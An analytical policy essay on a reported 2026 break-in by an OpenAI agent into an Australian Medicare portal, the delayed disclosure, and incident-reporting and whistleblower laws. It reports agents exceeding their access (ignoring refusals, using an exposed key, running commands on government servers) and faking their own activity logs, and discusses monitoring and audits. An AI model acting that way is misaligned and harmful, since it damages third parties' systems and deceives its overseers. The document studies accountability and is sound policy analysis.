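Gallagher gave a better reason for waiting. She said the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had done until officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on Tuesday 22 September, 12 days after OpenAI had offered one by email. The tabled documents record delays by OpenAI, so Services Australia was probably not responsible for all of the wait. The agency also depended on OpenAI to learn what had happened. It could look at its own server, but OpenAI had the record of the task it had given the agent and of every step the agent had taken.

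### What the prime minister blamed

Albanese announced the breach on Wednesday at a press conference in New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly. SBS News had reported it in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) by 7.14am on Thursday 24 September, Australian time.

He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government and called its use of a public inbox "unacceptable". He also criticised the agent, saying that the site had repeatedly refused it and that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He did not blame only OpenAI: a new taskforce would review how the government handles AI incidents, and investigators would ask why Australia's own agencies had not detected the break-in.

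Albanese's complaint about the delay was fair, since 83 of the 97 days had passed before OpenAI wrote to anyone. The government was responsible for most of the other 14. His own office didn't know about the breach for the first nine of those days, and he seems to have gone public about five days after his staff found out.

The announcement was also useful to him, since a foreign company's failure was a good example for his case that AI needs stricter regulation. Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*, a Romanian report, notes that it came just before he called for such regulation in a UN speech. But the technical briefing had taken place only about two days earlier, so he is unlikely to have been saving the news for the speech.

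Marles was too reassuring about three other sites that OpenAI's agents had visited. Albanese said only that the government had not confirmed any intrusion there. Marles said the visits appeared to have been "entirely normal" and to have involved only public information. OpenAI's statement five days later described something messier:

- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents had tried to get around the access controls and failed.
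- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents had found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey totals and settings. OpenAI could not tell how much of this the department had meant to be accessible.
- At the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, the site had returned operational logs and configuration details along with public data, but no individual crime records.

None of this did much damage, and Marles was presumably repeating what officials had told him. His confidence was mistaken, and it came only two days after a briefing that was supposed to settle the facts.

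### Kwon's evidence on 6 October

OpenAI apologised on 29 September in a blog post, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and admitted that it should have responded better. It promised money for cyber defences and for a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Albanese, who had been very critical five days earlier, welcomed the company's openness.

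A week later Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to give evidence to the parliamentary committee on AI. Altman had declined to appear. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, observes that Kwon was senior enough to show that the company was serious but would attract less coverage than Altman. Kwon read a statement to reporters and took no questions.

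He was more forthcoming inside. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he explained the delay by saying OpenAI "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected. He said the company had learned that it was better to warn people even when it had only partial information, and that it would now notify them immediately, send regular updates, and use channels that reached several parts of a government. It was also reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025 and would monitor new models more closely during training.

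Kwon then agreed with a suggestion that the break-in "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed Services Australia. The company deserves credit for sending that email, because it could probably have kept the break-in secret. Kwon's answer also means that the government had no working oversight of its own portal. Services Australia had 83 days to notice that a stranger had run commands on its server and written a file there, and it did not. The system's age can partly explain this failure. Gallagher has since closed the system and moved the data to a better-protected government site.

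OpenAI's promise of immediate notice is easy to check in future cases by comparing the date of an internal record with the date of the first warning. In the Medicare case, the gap was 29 days. At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". That was consistent with the three days Anthropic had taken in July, although Orr said it had found no Australian government cases to report. Both companies told the committee they would welcome compulsory reporting, which the government was considering for its planned AI law.

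### How the 97 days divide

The delay had four kinds of cause: not looking, checking facts, sending the notice to the wrong place, and managing the announcement. Each stage below is measured from one calendar date to the next.

| Stage | Dates | Days | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in; OpenAI records it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Not looking |
| OpenAI investigates before emailing | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | Checking facts, by OpenAI's account |
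| The email waits in the inbox | 10 to 11 September | 1 (35.5 hours) | Misdirected notice |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 | Checking facts |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 15 to about 19 September | 4 | Misdirected notice |
| Officials wait for OpenAI's technical briefing | About 19 to 22 September | 3 | Checking facts |
| Albanese prepares and makes the announcement | 22 to 24 September | 2 | Managing the announcement |

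Of the 97 days, 54 (56%) passed without anyone looking, 36 (37%) were spent checking facts, five were lost because notice went to the wrong place, and two were spent managing the announcement.

Several of these labels are debatable. OpenAI was searching in the last few weeks of the first stage, so "not looking" describes roughly the first month better than the whole 54 days. The government was partly to blame for the four days before the prime minister's office heard, because its technical staff could have passed the news up as soon as they confirmed the flaw. Those four days count as misdirected notice here because a call to the National Cyber Security Coordinator on 10 September would have avoided both that wait and the day and a half in the inbox. Officials were also thinking about publicity before 22 September, so managing the announcement may have taken up to five days.

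The cause of the 29-day delay at OpenAI is the largest uncertainty. The cause assigned here relies on the company's own account, which can't be checked against the documents tabled in Canberra. It is correct if OpenAI's messages from August show that engineers were still tracing what the agent had accessed. But if they show that the report was finished and managers were discussing how the news would look, most of those days should be attributed to managing the announcement, which would then account for up to about a third of the whole delay.

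## Rules meant to make disclosure cheaper than silence

OpenAI waited 29 days to tell the Australian government about a break-in it had already recorded, and no American law clearly required it to report the break-in. Governments have tried to speed up such reports by protecting people who come forward, fining companies that fail to report, and asking companies to promise audits.

A simple calculation shows what these measures have to achieve. Suppose an incident would cost a company an amount c in lost business and legal fees once the public heard of it. If the company stays silent, outsiders discover the incident anyway with probability p, and the company then pays c plus a fine F. Silence costs p(c + F) on average, so disclosure is cheaper when

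F > c(1 − p)/p

If the cost of disclosure, c, is $100 million and outsiders discover half of all hidden incidents, the fine for concealment has to exceed $100 million. If they discover 90%, about $11 million is enough, and at 99%, about $1 million. Better detection can therefore replace a very large fine. A government can also reduce c by protecting those who report.

Being caught hiding an incident does a company other harm, which deters it as a larger fine would. Share prices fell further after companies hid cyberattacks than after they disclosed them, and Cruise lost many of its senior staff. Some companies would report an incident simply because they thought it right.

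### Immunity for pilots who report mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had misread the same approach about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead, under what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

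Anyone involved in a flight, such as a pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic, can report a hazard or mistake to NASA. Analysts read the report, sometimes call the reporter for details, and alert the FAA or others if the danger is urgent. They then remove the reporter's name, send back a dated receipt, and may add the anonymous report to a public database.

The receipt is valuable because the FAA will not fine its holder or suspend their licence for an unintentional violation they reported within ten days, though it can still record the violation. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a lack of competence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The ten days run from when the person knew or should have known of the violation, so refusing to check doesn't extend the deadline.

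NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and now receives roughly 100,000 a year, about twenty times as many, with a total of more than two million. Reporting grew because airlines began forwarding their crews' reports electronically and people had decades to learn that NASA protected their names, not because flying became that much more dangerous.

These numbers are good evidence that people will report mistakes if they feel safe doing so, but weaker evidence that their reports prevent crashes. Airline accidents have become much rarer since 1976, but aircraft also gained better engines and systems that warn of mountains and other planes. NASA cautions that its database cannot show how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. The reports are most useful for finding hazards that nobody had noticed, such as a confusing chart that has misled several crews.

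AI companies would gain less than pilots do from a promise of immunity in exchange for reports. Pilots can lose the licence they need to work, while AI engineers don't need one. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack someone, because the main American computer crime law requires proof of intent. If that is right, developers already have much of the immunity that pilots must file a report to get. Reports would also be hard to keep anonymous, because only a few companies train the most advanced models. An AI scheme might work better for individual employees, who could report a near miss without first persuading their managers.

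### Four laws on AI incidents

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws requiring that some AI incidents be reported. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is already in force. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, say New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

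The state laws apply to "frontier" developers, which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The table draws on California's act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the EU's AI Act.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
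| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": injury, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from having enough facts to reasonably believe so | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
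| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours from having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

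In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

In New York and Illinois, the reporting deadline runs from when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred, so the developer can't delay it by continuing to investigate. If the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI recorded on 12 August, had counted as a critical safety incident, California's deadline would have been 27 August and New York's as early as 15 August.

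The European fines are much larger. For a company with annual revenue of €20 billion, a 3% fine is €600 million. By the calculation above, a $1 million state fine is enough to deter a company from concealing a $100 million incident only if exposure is almost certain. The state fines also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report.

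Under the state laws, a developer must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies and describe it briefly, but need not say when it discovered the incident. Without that date, an official cannot tell whether the company met the deadline. The incident-reporting sections also do not require the developer to warn the organisation whose systems its model has entered, so the German programmers whose wiki OpenAI's agents used might still have heard nothing.

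The public would also learn little from these reports. All three states exempt them from public records requests and will instead publish yearly summaries without the companies' names. California's first summary is due in January 2027, New York's in January 2028 and Illinois' by January 2029. Companies may report more candidly in private, as pilots do to NASA, but NASA publishes many of the pilots' individual accounts.

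The state laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception protects an executive who was wrong but had good reason to be confident, but not one who lied. The ban doesn't cover a company that says nothing, so it helps only if someone asks the company a direct question.

### Why the break-ins may not count

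Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the attack on Hugging Face against the definition of a critical safety incident that the three states share. It has four categories:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
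- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was injured at Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so deception was the only criterion the incident could have met. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but in July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. There was better evidence by September. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

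OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability, so it probably did not count as a test designed to provoke deception. The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. An agent that can break into a company unaided is more dangerous than one that can't, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the same is true of most improvements in AI. They consider a break-in with limited financial harm far from the mass deaths the definition is meant to cover.

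Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. A complete absence of reports could mean either that no incident has met the definition or that companies are widely disobeying the law.

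The gap was partly deliberate. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm. This is almost the reverse of aviation, where NASA collects reports of near misses and other investigators handle accidents. If officials receive a report only after someone has been hurt, they will often already know about the injury.

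The case for a narrow definition is reasonable. Under a wider one, a small state office could miss the one important report among thousands about harmless errors, and companies would spend time on paperwork instead of repairs. But NASA handles about 100,000 aviation reports a year, while California would hear from only a few developers. Arnold and Llerena suggest a wider definition that requires quick notice of urgent incidents and allows more time for most others. They also object that developers must currently judge catastrophic risk before they report, even though one purpose of reporting is to gather the facts needed for that judgment.

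In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations, published on 18 November, include wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Most of these changes would need new legislation.

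Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He was running for Congress at the time, but former opponents now agree that SB 53 needs strengthening. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the 2026 break-ins did not trigger SB 53 and that OpenAI now wants the law to go further.

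### Enforcement in Europe and plans in Australia

The European definition has a similar gap. To count as serious, an incident must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think the Hugging Face attack arguably led to none of these. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office anyway.

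The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. In some, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq, it asked about model safety, security, monitoring and outside evaluations. The Commission did not publicly name the recipients. One of its executive vice-presidents, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models, a description that fits both OpenAI and Anthropic.

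Accounts differ on whether the Commission has gone beyond requesting information. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and "opened an investigation". But "investigation" could mean requests for information, which come before any formal proceedings. It is therefore safer to say that the Commission has made formal inquiries than that it has opened a case against OpenAI.

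Even these inquiries give the EU's AI Office an advantage over California's emergency office, which has no express power under SB 53 to demand a company's records. The AI Office doesn't have to prove that an incident was reportable before checking whether a company is managing its risks. If the company's answers are inadequate, the office can test the model, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. California's narrow reporting law does not prevent every inquiry, though. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

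Australia's government is considering compulsory reporting as part of the AI law it plans for 2027. Judging by the Medicare breach, any draft should require developers to report as soon as they have good reason to suspect a break-in, and should name an office that is certain to read the report the same day. A fixed deadline would have been much less useful if OpenAI could have met it by emailing an inbox for security tips.

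### The White House accord

The American federal government has relied on voluntary promises instead. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Fischer and Presta describe it as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. The Associated Press reports that the commitments cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

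About two weeks earlier, Axios had reported his view that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". CalMatters reports that he also called demands to slow AI development a "conspiracy".

A supporter could argue that a president acts faster than a legislature and is less likely to be stuck with a bad definition. California spent two years writing a reporting law that apparently missed the first major incident. The accord applied to six large companies at once, so there was less risk that one would fall behind by paying for audits its competitors avoided. It could also bring in outside auditors before Illinois requires them in 2028.

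Critics reply that Washington is leaving AI companies "to police themselves", in the words of Newsom's November announcement, which Random Lengths News published. Trump had said approvingly that the companies would "self-police". Newsom is a likely presidential candidate and had vetoed a stricter law himself, so he has political reasons to draw the contrast. But OpenAI, which signed the accord, has also urged Congress to pass national rules, including clear incident reporting, before it adjourns.

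The accord's value depends largely on whom the auditors can tell. If they report only to a company's board, they may correct the directors' mistaken confidence, but outsiders will be no more likely to learn about an incident the board decides to hide. Deloitte warned the Post Office about Horizon, for example, but the Post Office still issued a public denial.

Trump's remark about guardrails concerns who should make decisions about AI, and doesn't show that he overestimates what he knows about particular systems. But even a strong president depends on prompt reports. Being more decisive would not have let Jimmy Carter act sooner on the false missile alarm of June 1980, or Anthony Albanese on the Medicare breach, because the news took days to reach them.

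### Employees who carry bad news upwards

Whistleblower laws can help when employees' warnings do not reach the company's leaders. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

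Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and give each one who reports a monthly update on the company's response. The company's officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once every three months, except for any that accuse them. This addresses structural secrecy because middle managers cannot keep a report from the board indefinitely. It also makes it harder for directors to claim later that nobody told them.

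Three months can be too long for a report to reach the board. OpenAI's on-call staff noticed the agents' messages two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Even if someone had filed an internal report that day, the board might not have seen it until September. The monthly update goes to the employee who filed the report, who already knows about the danger.

The protection also covers few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. As enacted, SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who happened to find an agent's messages might not qualify. She could still rely on California's general whistleblower law if she reported a legal violation, but a break-in outside the reporting definition might not involve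 a violation.

Illinois' rules are nearly identical but also protect reports to the state's emergency agency. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. Neither California's nor Illinois' new protections cover an employee who warns the organisation her company's model has entered, though that organisation may need the warning most urgently.

### Penalties that reward not looking

A company can report only what it knows, so a reporting law may encourage it to know less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its logs contain evidence of a break-in that would cost $100 million to disclose, and that outsiders would discover half of such break-ins. If the company searches the logs and obeys the law, its expected cost is $10 million. If it never searches, its expected cost is $5 million, and it pays no fine for failing to report something it didn't know about. Under the law, not searching saves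 the company an expected $5 million, plus the cost of the search.

Rod Ismay's advice to the Post Office against an independent review of Horizon shows that organisations do think this way. But a search can also save money by stopping an incident before it grows. OpenAI and Anthropic both searched their logs after the Hugging Face attack, though no law clearly required it. By then other people were looking too, so staying ignorant had become riskier.

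Arnold and Llerena identify a related problem with duties that apply only when a company does a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have an incentive to skip them or do them badly. SB 53 imposes such a duty by requiring large developers to give the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess this risk, and they face fines for not following it, but they write the framework themselves.

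The usual reply is to make monitoring compulsory, so that not looking is a violation. OpenAI has proposed this for California, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls. OpenAI says it already does this, so the rule might cost its competitors more. The rule would still remove the advantage of ignorance if the fine for not monitoring were large enough. In the example above, the fine would have to exceed $5 million plus the cost of the search, and be larger still if regulators might not notice that the company had stopped looking.

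A monitoring duty also weakens the protection that silence gives in Dye's model, because a leader whose company is legally required to monitor its agents can't easily claim that she had no way of finding out.

A company that wants to find few incidents could still install a cheap monitoring system that misses most of them. Outside audits are meant to catch this. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, so it can't withhold an unwelcome report entirely.

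But the Illinois audit covers the part of the act on safety frameworks, and the duty to report incidents is in another part. An auditor would examine the developer's internal controls and its plans for identifying incidents, but the act does not expressly require her to search the logs for incidents the developer failed to report. The developer also chooses the auditor and may restrict her note-taking to protect trade secrets.

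The auditor could test the monitoring more directly by planting harmless simulated break-ins in the records without warning the monitoring staff. If the staff reported only two out of ten, the company would have to explain why it had been confident in its monitoring.
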